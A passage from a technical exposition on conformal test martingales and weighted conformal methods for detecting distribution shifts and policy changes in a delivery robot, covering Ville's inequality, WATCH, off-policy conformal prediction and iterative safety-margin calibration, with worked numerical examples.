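A slowly wearing wheel may raise the score of every delivery a little without pushing any of them past the alarm threshold. The p-values might run 0.2, 0.08, 0.15, 0.1 and so on, never falling below 0.05, but a long series like this would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. A sequential test accumulates this evidence across deliveries to test the calibration assumption that old and new deliveries are exchangeable.

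### Betting against uniform p-values

When deliveries are exchangeable, we can compute p-values that are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 (the next subsection explains how). Imagine a gambler who bets that they are not. She starts with a capital of 1. Before each delivery she picks a *betting function* $f_t$, which is never negative and has an area of 1 under its graph between 0 and 1. When the p-value $p_t$ arrives, she multiplies her capital by $f_t(p_t)$, so a function that is high near 0 pays off if small p-values are common. After $t$ deliveries she has

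$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} f_i(p_i).$$

For a uniform p-value, the average of $f_t(p_t)$ is the area under the graph, which is 1. While nothing has changed, no bet gains anything on average:

$$E[M_t \mid p_1, \dots, p_{t-1}] = M_{t-1}.$$

A process with this property is a *martingale*. One that also starts at 1 and never falls below 0 is a *test martingale*, and if it bets on conformal p-values, a *conformal test martingale*. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, bounds the chance that the capital ever becomes large by luck:

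$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as her capital reaches $c$. Stopping keeps the game fair, so her average capital is still 1 at every time $t$. She holds at least $c$ in the runs where she has stopped by then, so $c$ times the probability that she has stopped by time $t$ is at most 1.

A simple choice is the *power martingale*, which uses $f(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, and a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by about 2.24. Four such p-values in a row raise the capital from 1 to 2.24, 5, 11.2 and 25. This exceeds the threshold of 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent over a run of any length. P-values above 0.25 reduce the capital, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

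One odd delivery with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by only 5, so it doesn't set off the alarm by itself. If the worn wheel's p-values repeat in the same order, the capital passes 20 at the tenth delivery.

### The scores used for comparison

The bets are fair only if the p-values are independent, and this depends on which earlier scores we rank each new score against. In the *online* version, each score joins the comparison set after its own test:

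$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : S_i > S_t\} + U_t\,\#\{i \le t : S_i = S_t\}}{t},$$

where $U_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. For exchangeable scores, these p-values are exactly independent and uniform. Roughly, this is because the rank of the newest score carries no information about the order of the earlier ones. If the third delivery has the highest score of three, we still don't know whether the second scored higher than the first.

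P-values computed against a fixed calibration set are dependent, just like those within a batch. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out the exact odds. The $n$ calibration scores divide the number line into $n+1$ slots. If $N_j$ of the earlier new scores fell into slot $j$, the $t$-th new score falls there with probability

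$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}.$$

Comparing every new delivery with the same nineteen calibration deliveries makes the p-values dependent. The first new delivery lands in the top slot, above all nineteen, with probability 1/20. If it does, the second also lands there with probability 2/21, and after four in a row the fifth does so with probability 5/24, or 21 per cent. Four in a row, which would take the power martingale to 25, are 18 times as likely as they would be under independence. A betting strategy that learns from past p-values can exploit this dependence and accumulate wealth even though the distribution hasn't changed. In simulations in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026), this pushed the false-alarm rate well above its nominal level, especially for small calibration sets. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise warn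 that Ville's bound doesn't automatically cover p-values from a fixed split.

A different weakness of the online version is that, after a change, the new scores enter the comparison set and gradually come to look normal. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream to red ones. In one run, the test's capital stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

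Two recent methods keep the calibration set fixed and correct the bets. Shaer and colleagues draw a confidence band around the estimated distribution of normal scores and charge each bet in proportion to the band's width. At 95 per cent confidence, the bets gain only if the p-values average more than 0.043 away from 0.5 with 1,000 calibration cases, or more than 0.30 away with 20. Kuang and Xia instead use the exact odds above to make each bet fair, which costs much less when the calibration set is small. They compared the methods on streams of corrupted images, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80 per cent of the most severe corruptions:

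| Calibration images | Exact odds | Confidence band | Online p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | more than 5,000 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 94 | 40 |

For a robot, where each calibration case is a whole delivery, the first row is the most relevant.

### Why the gambler must not see the scores

The gambler may see earlier p-values but not the scores behind them. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that for binary data, a test martingale with access to the full data history can never gain.

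A short argument shows why. Record each delivery as 1 if it was late and 0 if it was on time, and let $M$ be the capital after some sequence of records. Exchangeable data include independent tosses of a coin with any probability $\theta$ of a 1, and for $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, every finite sequence is possible. The next bet must therefore be fair or unfavourable for all these coins at once:

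$$\theta M(1) + (1-\theta) M(0) \le M,$$

where $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ are the capital after a 1 and after a 0. Letting $\theta$ approach 1 gives $M(1) \le M$, and letting it approach 0 gives $M(0) \le M$. The capital cannot rise, whatever happens next.

P-values avoid this problem because they are uniform under every exchangeable distribution, so the same bet can be fair under all of them. But this requires withholding the scores from the gambler. If typical scores are around 2 and the first delivery scored 10, the second will probably score lower and get a p-value above 0.5. A gambler who had seen the 10 could win by betting on this. She cannot infer the 10 from the first p-value, which comes from ranking one score against itself and is simply the random number $U_1$.

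*Testing exchangeability* also constructs a test that uses the full data. Its running total is an *e-process*, which for each exchangeable distribution stays below some test martingale. That martingale may differ between distributions, and the e-process is not a martingale, but the same bound on false alarms still holds.

### Bets that find changes sooner

While nothing is wrong, the capital usually shrinks. Its average stays at 1 only because of rare large gains. With the power martingale at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a normal delivery typically multiplies the capital by about 0.82, so after 100 normal deliveries about four billionths of it is left. The gambler must win back this loss before the alarm can sound.

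Vovk and colleagues suggest using either CUSUM, which compares the capital with its lowest earlier value, or a related sum called the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. With a threshold of $c$, both guarantee an average of at least $c$ deliveries before the first false alarm, but they no longer bound the chance of ever raising one.

Splitting the starting capital keeps the stronger guarantee. The gambler sets aside one share for each possible starting time and leaves it untouched until then. The shares add up to 1, so the total is still a test martingale. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use shares that shrink only slightly faster than $1/s$ for starting time $s$. The table shows how many p-values of 0.05 in a row the power martingale needs to reach 20 with these shares. The last column counts only the share that starts right after the change, so the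 true number may be slightly lower.

| Normal deliveries before the change | Single capital | Split capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 28 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 244 | 18 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period, whereas with restarted bets the delay need only grow with the logarithm of that length. In their simulation, restarting made detection about 350 times faster when the change occurred at the latest time they tried. Liu and colleagues combined restarts with the confidence band of Shaer and colleagues. After 8,000 clean images, their method detected corrupted ones within a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the original. They also prove that logarithmic growth is unavoidable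 for any method that bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one given both distributions in advance.

The shape of the bet also affects which changes the test detects. A common choice is $f(p) = 1 + \epsilon(p - 1/2)$, which gains only if the average p-value moves away from 0.5. If a fault makes some deliveries rougher and others smoother, the average may not move. Kuang and Xia therefore add a bet on p-values being far from 0.5 in either direction. This bet detected nearly all such symmetric changes within 1,000 observations, while the bet on the average detected almost none. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) extends the common bet to also detect changes in spread and skewness by replacing the straight line with higher-degree polynomials.

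The choice of score can affect the delay even more. In the wine experiment, the median delay ranged from 29 red wines, with a score based on distance from the training data, to 720, with one model's absolute prediction error as the score.

### Testing steps and testing episodes

If an engineer gives such a test single steps, it will react to ordinary driving, because the steps of a delivery aren't exchangeable. *Conformal testing* (2022) simulated binary sequences from a Markov chain, and the evidence against exchangeability, measured by the e-process from *Testing exchangeability*, reached about $10^{90}$ in the harder of two cases and $10^{1660}$ in the easier one.

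Han, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using forecasts that cover 96 future steps. Successive scores share 95 of their 96 error terms, much as a robot's scores overlap when summed over a sliding window. In simulations where nothing changed, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm limit raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every score used fresh errors, but in 58 or 59 when the scores overlapped. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee for a scoring model fixed at the true values, but this works only if the dependence ends within the gap.

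The test is more useful with one score per delivery, because deliveries that start afresh are exchangeable as long as the starting states $p(s_0)$, the transitions $T$ and the policy $\pi$ all stay the same. While they do, a threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent over the robot's entire service life. The test may need several deliveries to raise an alarm, so it complements the alarm within each delivery but cannot replace it.

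Like any alarm based on ranks, this one doesn't show which of the three has changed, but an engineer can still separate some causes. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) multiplies two martingales for labelled data, one that reacts to changes in the mix of labels and another to changes within each label. If the label is the destination, an engineer could use the two martingales to tell a new mix of destinations from a change in how deliveries to the same office turn out. They still couldn't tell a waxed floor from a retrained network this way, because the second martingale would react to both.

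Conformal test martingales can raise an alarm over a harmless change and miss a harmful one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that they don't generally distinguish the two. When a harmful change came early in deployment, only a small fraction of runs detected it, although it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. When the change was present from the first observation, the martingale's capital didn't grow at all, because the observations were exchangeable with each other. A robot that is already faulty during calibration will pass the test for the same reason.

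The scoring model should also stay frozen because a model that keeps learning can adapt to a change and make it harder to detect. In the forecasting experiments by Han and colleagues, the learning model adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high.

### WATCH and expected changes

Sometimes the operator expects a change and wants an alarm only for anything beyond it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do this by giving the calibration cases unequal weights:

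$$p^w = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\big(\mathbf{1}\{S_i > S_{n+1}\} + U\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i = S_{n+1}\}\big), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{g(X_i)}{f(X_i)}.$$

Here $X_i$ is the input of case $i$, $f$ and $g$ are the densities of the inputs before and after the expected change, and the weights add up to 1. Cases whose inputs become more common after the change get larger weights.

Suppose the share of deliveries through the east corridor rises from 20 to 80 per cent. East deliveries then have a relative weight of 4, and west deliveries have a relative weight of 1/4. Of 99 calibration deliveries, 20 went east. Four of those 20 scored higher than a new east delivery, and no west deliveries did. With $U = 1$, the ordinary p-value is 0.05 and the weighted p-value is $20/103.75$, or about 0.19, so the delivery no longer looks unusual after weighting.

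WATCH starts with equal weights and runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. When the second martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converts its output into weights. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, either the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the weights are wrong, for instance because the new inputs lie outside the calibration data. Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to the inputs if the second martingale has also detected a change, and to the relation between inputs and outcomes if it hasn't.

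One experiment on medical spending data introduced a harmless change in the inputs after 500 test cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm although its prediction intervals still covered at least 90 per cent of outcomes. WATCH adapted to the change, kept its coverage and raised no alarm. On images with increasing brightness corruption, WATCH raised no alarm at the two milder levels but did at the most severe. For harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the weights hardly affected how quickly the alarm came. The table gives the average delay in observations, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1 per cent. The last column shows results for a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which tests directly how often the prediction intervals miss.

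| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking misses directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The theorem behind WATCH requires the true density ratio, but the experiments used an estimate. It also requires *bag sufficiency*, meaning that each new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding a counterexample with three observations to their original theorem. Steps within a delivery violate it because the next state depends on which state came last. For efficiency, WATCH also stops adding cases to the calibration set once it starts to adapt. Using a fixed set makes the p-values dependent again, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

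None of these experiments involved a policy. To use WATCH on the retrained robot, an engineer could take one step from each delivery, at a time fixed in advance, with the state and action as the input and the next state as the outcome. A new policy changes only the inputs. A waxed floor changes the outcomes, but it also changes the inputs of later steps, because a robot that slides ends up in different places. Both martingales may then raise an alarm, and WATCH would attribute it to the inputs. If the engineer scores whole deliveries instead, the weights must compare the probabilities of whole episodes. The next section derives these weights from the two policies.

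## Proofs for a policy that has changed

Suppose the makers retrain the robot's network, replacing the old policy $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$. The transition probabilities $T$ and the starting-state distribution $p(s_0)$ stay the same, and the alarm's threshold still comes from deliveries made under $\pi$.

### An uncorrected alarm

Let $P$ and $P'$ be the distributions of episodes under the old and new policies. As explained in the first section, the probability of an alarm at a given threshold can rise by at most the total variation distance between them. If the new episode is independent of the calibration set, averaging over calibration sets gives

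$$P'(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, P').$$

Nobody can compute this distance directly, because both distributions depend on the unknown transitions. But we can bound it by comparing the policies alone. Suppose that in every state, the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities is at most $\delta$. Imagine an old robot and a new robot starting in the same state, with the same wheel slips and the same people stepping out of the lift. We can couple their random choices so that, in any shared state, they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as they do, they also reach the same next state. Their episodes can differ only if they part at one of the $H$ steps, so

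$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P') \le 1-(1-\delta)^H \le H\delta.$$

If the two policies differ by 0.001 at each of 200 steps, $H\delta$ is 0.2, so an alarm set to 5 per cent could go off on up to 25 per cent of normal deliveries. The slightly tighter middle expression lowers this limit to 23 per cent. The actual rate can come close to that. For example, if the new policy sounds a horn with probability 0.001 at each step, the old one never did, and the horn always produces a high score, about 22 per cent of normal deliveries will set off the alarm.

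Most small changes do less harm. Suppose both policies add normally distributed noise to the steering. A difference of 0.001 then corresponds to shifting the average steering angle by 0.0025 standard deviations of the noise. Pinsker's inequality gives a sharper bound here, based on the sum of the squared shifts. It limits the distance to 0.018, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 7 per cent. But if the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit rises to 0.71. If a network always picks one exact motor setting in a given state, even a tiny change to that setting makes the distance in that state 1, so the bound is useless.

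### Reweighting the old episodes

Another approach is to give more weight to old episodes that resemble what the new policy does. The right weight is the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable an episode $\tau$ is under the new policy than under the old one. Using the formula for $P(\tau)$ from the first section,

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P'(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \frac{p(s_0)\prod_t \pi'(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

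The starting probability and all the transition probabilities cancel, so an engineer can compute the weight without a model of the building, using only the probabilities that the two networks assign to the recorded actions. If the networks' probabilities differ at only two steps, where the old network gave both chosen actions 0.5 and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.3, the weight is $1.2 \times 0.6 = 0.72$.

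Write $w_i$ for the weight of calibration episode $i$ and $w_{n+1}$ for that of the new episode. The weighted p-value is

$$p^w = \frac{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i},$$

which becomes the ordinary p-value if all weights are equal. The alarm goes off if $p^w \le \alpha$. For independent episodes, the proof follows the rank argument:

1. Shuffle the $n$ old episodes together with the new one. Given the shuffled collection, episode $i$ is the new one with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$, because treating it as new replaces $P(\tau_i)$ with $P'(\tau_i) = w_i P(\tau_i)$.
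2. Call an episode extreme if the episodes that score at least as high, itself included, carry at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. As in the unweighted proof, the extreme episodes together then carry at most a share $\alpha$.
3. The alarm goes off exactly when the new episode is extreme. By step 1, this has probability at most $\alpha$.

The weights in WATCH, the sequential test from the previous section, work the same way. The proof requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy may take. If the robot never used the east corridor under the old policy, its logs contain no east deliveries to reweight. The same problem arises when the old and new policies are networks that each pick one exact motor setting, because the new network's settings will hardly ever occur in the old logs.

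### Long episodes and few useful weights

The guarantee holds for episodes of any length, but the product in $w$ varies more widely as it gains factors. Suppose the robot makes 100 independent choices between left and right. The old policy picks left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. Each left turn multiplies the weight by 1.2 and each right turn by 0.8. A typical delivery under the old policy, with 50 left turns, has a weight of 0.13, while one with 60 left turns has a weight of 7.5. A few unusual deliveries therefore account for most of the total weight.

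A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that would give about the same precision. For $n$ episodes it is roughly $n / E[w^2]$, where the average is over the old policy. For one choice,

$$E[w^2] = 0.5 \times 1.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 1.04,$$

and for 100 independent choices it is $1.04^{100} \approx 50.5$. So 1,000 calibration deliveries are worth only about 20. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, always with 1,000 old deliveries and an old probability of 0.5.

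| Number of choices | New probability 0.51 | New probability 0.6 | New probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 996 | 676 | 227 |
| 50 | 980 | 141 | less than 1 |
| 100 | 961 | 20 | less than 1 |
| 200 | 923 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

The bound on false alarms still holds, but the detector can no longer raise an alarm on some deliveries. The new delivery's weight is part of the numerator of $p^w$, so a delivery with a very large weight can't get a small p-value. In the example with 100 choices, if the calibration weights add up to 1,000, their average total, any delivery with a weight above 53 has a p-value above 0.05 even if its score is the highest recorded. Deliveries with 65 or more left turns have weights this large, and they make up about 18 per cent of the new policy's deliveries.

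Only steps where the policies differ contribute to the problem. If each delivery includes one choice of corridor, and retraining changes only how often the robot takes the east one, from 20 to 80 per cent, then $E[w^2]$ is 3.25 and 1,000 old deliveries are equivalent to about 308 under the new policy.

### Off-policy conformal prediction

Researchers developed these weighted methods mainly for *off-policy evaluation*, which uses logs from an old policy to predict how well a new one would do before anyone runs it. Performance here means the *return*, the sum of the rewards collected during an episode. The conformal versions give an interval that contains the new policy's return with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

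Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, treat problems with a single decision per case, such as which item to recommend to a visitor. With the true weights, their intervals reach at least the nominal coverage for any sample size. With estimated weights $\hat w$, they lose at most

$$\Delta_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,\lvert \hat w - w \rvert,$$

where the average is again over the old policy.

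This formula also applies to the uncorrected alarm, which sets $\hat w = 1$ everywhere. In that case $\tfrac12 E\lvert 1-w\rvert$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions. In the example with 100 left-right choices, this distance is about 0.69, so the guaranteed upper bound on the false alarm rate of an uncorrected 5 per cent alarm rises to 74 per cent. Estimated weights improve the guarantee only if they are closer to the true weights, on average, than 1 is.

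*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects old cases instead of only weighting them. For each old case, the method draws an action from a third policy and keeps the case if that action matches the one taken. The third policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi'/\pi$, the new policy's probability divided by the old one's. Suppose the old policy goes left 80 per cent of the time and the new one 50 per cent. The third policy then goes left 20 per cent of the time and right 80 per cent, so the matches are 16 per cent of all cases in each direction, as the new policy requires. If the comparison action came from the new policy instead, the matches would be 40 per cent of all cases going left and 10 per cent going right, so 80 per cent of the kept cases would still go left. Selection also changes the mix of starting states, which the method corrects with weights.

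Coverage is at least nominal for any sample size if the engineer knows the old policy's action probabilities. If the engineer has to estimate them, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which a video app showed some users a pop-up recommending the search function. At a nominal coverage of 90 per cent, four versions of the method covered between 89.6 and 91.0 per cent of outcomes.

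That experiment had one decision per user. When there are several decisions in a row, the method keeps an episode only if every action matches, so the number of usable episodes falls exponentially with the number of decisions. In the left-right example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, each choice eliminates half the remaining episodes, and after ten choices about one in 1,000 is left. Weighting the episodes instead would preserve the equivalent of 676 of every 1,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a version that weights all episodes, and it performed much better than plain selection in their two-stage simulations.

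Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach of Taufiq and colleagues to whole episodes. The guarantees are the same, with nominal coverage under the true weights and a loss of at most $\Delta_w$ under estimated ones. They average the likelihood ratio over all episodes with the same starting state and return, which evens out some of the extreme ratios. An alarm could instead average over episodes with the same anomaly score. If the left and right turns had no effect on the score, the averaged weights would all be 1 and no precision would be lost.

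The averages are hard to estimate. Foffano and colleagues explain that when the policies differ and episodes are long, most ratios are close to zero and a few are enormous, so a network trained to predict them tends to output zero. In their tests, an agent ordered stock for a small warehouse over 20 or 40 rounds. The old policy ordered at random with probability 0.4 and the new one with a probability between 0.15 and 0.65; otherwise, both followed the best rule. At 0.65, a single round can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to 1.625, which compounds to about 16,000 over 20 rounds and 270 million over 40. The conformal intervals came closer to the nominal 90 per cent coverage than those from a standard reweighting method without a guarantee. In the 40-round tests, that method's coverage fell quickly as the difference between the policies grew.

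Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, avoid long products by using only short stretches of an episode. They consider a task without a fixed end, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, for some $\gamma$ below 1. For each recorded state, they add up the next $k$ observed rewards and sample the rest of the return from a learned model. The weights then need only $k$ action ratios, together with a correction for how often each starting state occurs. In the limit of infinite calibration data, coverage falls short of the nominal level by at most

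$$\tfrac12\,E\,\lvert\hat w - w\rvert + \sqrt{2L\gamma^k W},$$

where the first term is averaged over the recorded time steps, $W$ measures the error of the return model, and $L$ bounds the density of the returns. A larger $k$ reduces the influence of the model but makes the weights harder to estimate. With $\gamma = 0.8$, as in two of their simulations, going from one step to five shrinks the second term by 36 per cent. Coverage stayed near the nominal 90 per cent for every $k$ from 1 to 5, whereas intervals taken directly from the return model covered too little. The change of policy was mild, with action probabilities shifting by no more than about 0.1.

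| Method | Decisions per case | Coverage with true weights | Coverage with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufiq and colleagues | one | at least nominal, any sample size | nominal minus $\Delta_w$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | one or a few | at least nominal, any sample size | nominal in the limit |
| Foffano and colleagues | a fixed number | at least nominal, any sample size | nominal minus $\Delta_w$ |
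| Gan and colleagues | unlimited | in the limit, minus the model error | in the limit, minus both errors |

### From a return interval to an alarm

These four methods predict returns, but a return interval can also serve as an alarm. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second a delivery takes, and the method predicts that 95 per cent of deliveries from the current start state will score above −240. The alarm goes off if a delivery takes 240 seconds or longer. If the prediction has 95 per cent coverage under the new policy, at most 5 per cent of that policy's deliveries will set off the alarm.

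An alarm based on the return generally can't sound until the episode ends, because later rewards might make up for a bad start. If every reward is a penalty, the running total can only fall, so the alarm can sound as soon as the total reaches the limit. The alarm misses anything that doesn't affect the rewards, such as a camera fault on a delivery that arrives on time.

To detect such faults, an engineer can replace the return with the largest anomaly score of the episode. The weighted proof still applies because it holds for any number computed from an episode. The result of Gan and colleagues does not apply in the same way because it relies on later rewards counting less, whereas a high anomaly score matters as much at the end of a delivery as at the start.

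### Raising the threshold before a policy change

Likelihood ratios don't help when both policies are deterministic. An alternative is to bound how much the new policy can raise the largest score when both policies run the same delivery, with the same wheel slips and passers-by. If that bound is $M$, an alarm with threshold $c + M$ goes off under the new policy only if the original alarm, with threshold $c$, would have gone off under the old one. Its false-alarm rate therefore stays at most $\alpha$. If $c$ is 3.4 and $M$ is 0.3, the new threshold is 3.7, but the alarm then misses anomalies that score between the two.

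Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply this idea to vehicles that move among people or other vehicles. A car's planner predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of every path within a radius $r$ of the prediction. The score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during a run. But the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan changes the scores from which the radius was calibrated. The method works in rounds:

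1. Run the current plan $\pi_j$ many times and record how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction.
2. Compute a radius $q_j$ that, with confidence $1-\delta$, contains the pedestrian's path in a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of runs under this plan.
3. Choose the next radius so that
$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$
where the last factor is the largest change in the car's controls at any time step, and $\beta$ bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of that change.
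4. Compute the next plan with this radius, check that it meets the safety constraint, and repeat.

Step 3 is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. One solution is to search for a radius that satisfies the inequality. Another is to assume that the controls change by at most $L$ per unit of radius. Writing $\kappa = \beta L$, it is then enough that $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1} - r_j\rvert$. If $\kappa < 1$ and the measured radius $q_j$ is below the current one, the smallest solution is

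$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In one case study, the initial radius $r_0$ was 8 metres, $\kappa$ was 0.6 and the first calibration gave about 1.31 metres. The next radius was $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 \approx 3.82$ metres. The radius shrinks gradually because a sudden drop to 1.31 metres would change the plan, and with it the other agents' behaviour, by more than the margin covers.

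The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the car's motion and the pedestrian's reactions are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a small change in the car's controls causes at most a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's path. Real pedestrians may violate this. Someone at the kerb might cross if the car slows a little and wait if it doesn't, so a tiny difference in speed can change their position by metres. The second assumption is a safe start, meaning that the initial radius is large enough for the first plan to be safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

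The confidence $1-\delta$ also applies to each round separately. Over twenty rounds at 95 per cent, the 5 per cent failure probabilities can add up to 100 per cent, so there is no joint guarantee. To be 95 per cent confident in all twenty rounds, an engineer can require 99.75 per cent in each, which needs more runs or a larger radius.

### The two case studies

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set a target of 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence in both studies. In the simulation of a car and a pedestrian, which used 1,000 runs per round, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction deliberately ignored this. The radius settled at about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When the planner recalibrated in each round but left out the extra margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Two versions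 that never repeated the calibration kept a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

Coverage here means that the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region. If the pedestrian leaves it, the prediction was wrong, but there won't necessarily be a collision, particularly if the pedestrian is moving away from the car.

The other study simulated a quadcopter flying among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, which allowed straighter flight and raised the cumulative reward from about 1.6 to 2.68, while coverage stayed above 90 per cent. But none of the four methods compared led to a collision, even the one without the extra margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little between rounds. The study therefore shows that the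 method can remove unnecessary caution, but it provides little evidence that the margin prevents accidents. The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa < 1/3$, and the study used $\kappa = 0.6$. The radius settled anyway, and the safety guarantee doesn't depend on convergence.

### Successors to the iterative planner

Even a correctly calibrated safety margin can make a safe system unsafe. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove this with a simple example. A vehicle on a line must keep its position $x$ at or above 0. Its model assumes that a positive control moves it to the right, but in reality a positive control moves it to the left:

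$$\text{model: } \dot x = u, \qquad \text{reality: } \dot x = -(1+x)\,u.$$

The old controller always applies $u = -0.3$, which moves the vehicle right and keeps it safe in every run. Calibrating the model's error over two seconds of these runs, at 90 per cent coverage, gives a margin of about 1.34. A new controller then uses the model and this margin to guard against moving left. For every starting position between 0 and 1, it applies a positive control, which drives the vehicle left and out of the safe region in every run. The calibration was valid for the old controller, but the new one produces larger model errors than any in the calibration data.

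The proposed method applies the same rounds of calibration and inflation to the error of a learned dynamics model. Its guarantee begins with the second round, so it does not need a safe start, but the first round may be unsafe. Its sensitivity constant, which plays the role of $\beta$, grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the required margin can become very large. Engineers can estimate a smaller constant from data, but this lowers the confidence level.

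*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adapts the approach to teams of robots. Because robots on the same mission influence each other, their scores are dependent, so the method reduces each mission to one score per class of robot, just as the alarms in an earlier section reduce an episode to its largest score. For a team of five that tolerates one violation, this is the second-highest of the five robots' scores, so a radius that contains it also contains the scores of at least four robots. Ten missions with five robots each therefore count as ten calibration cases rather than fifty.

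Cherenson and Panagou also need fewer calibration runs. To find $q_j$, the 2025 planner uses a general inequality that needs at least 150 runs for 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. Cherenson and Panagou use exact binomial probabilities, which need only 29. If no margin satisfies the inequality in step 3, their method returns to a large initial margin, which has to be safe in every round.

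### Limiting the new policy

The makers can also keep the old calibration and restrict the new policy. Suppose no episode is more than $\beta$ times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. Then for any event $A$,

$$P'(A) = E\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau \in A\}\big] \le \beta\,P(A),$$

where the average is over the old policy. A 5 per cent alarm then has a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent if $\beta = 2$. To keep the rate at 5 per cent, the engineer calibrates the alarm at 2.5 per cent, which requires at least 39 deliveries instead of 19. The cap also limits the damage to the weights. $E[w^2]$ can't exceed $\beta$, so 1,000 old deliveries are worth at least $1000/\beta$.

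This restriction is tight for long episodes. If the policies can differ at each of 200 steps, then under a cap of 2 on the whole episode, the new policy can raise the probability of any action by only about 0.35 per cent of its old value. If they differ only at one junction, the new policy can double the probability of a turn there.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy $\pi_0$ to determine how large the cap can be. The method also requires an improved but untested policy $\pi_1$ and a loss, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The aim is to keep the average loss below a tolerance $\alpha$ while using $\pi_1$ as much as possible.

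Rejection sampling can produce policies between the two. The robot draws an action $a$ from $\pi_1$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \beta\,\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}\right\}.$$

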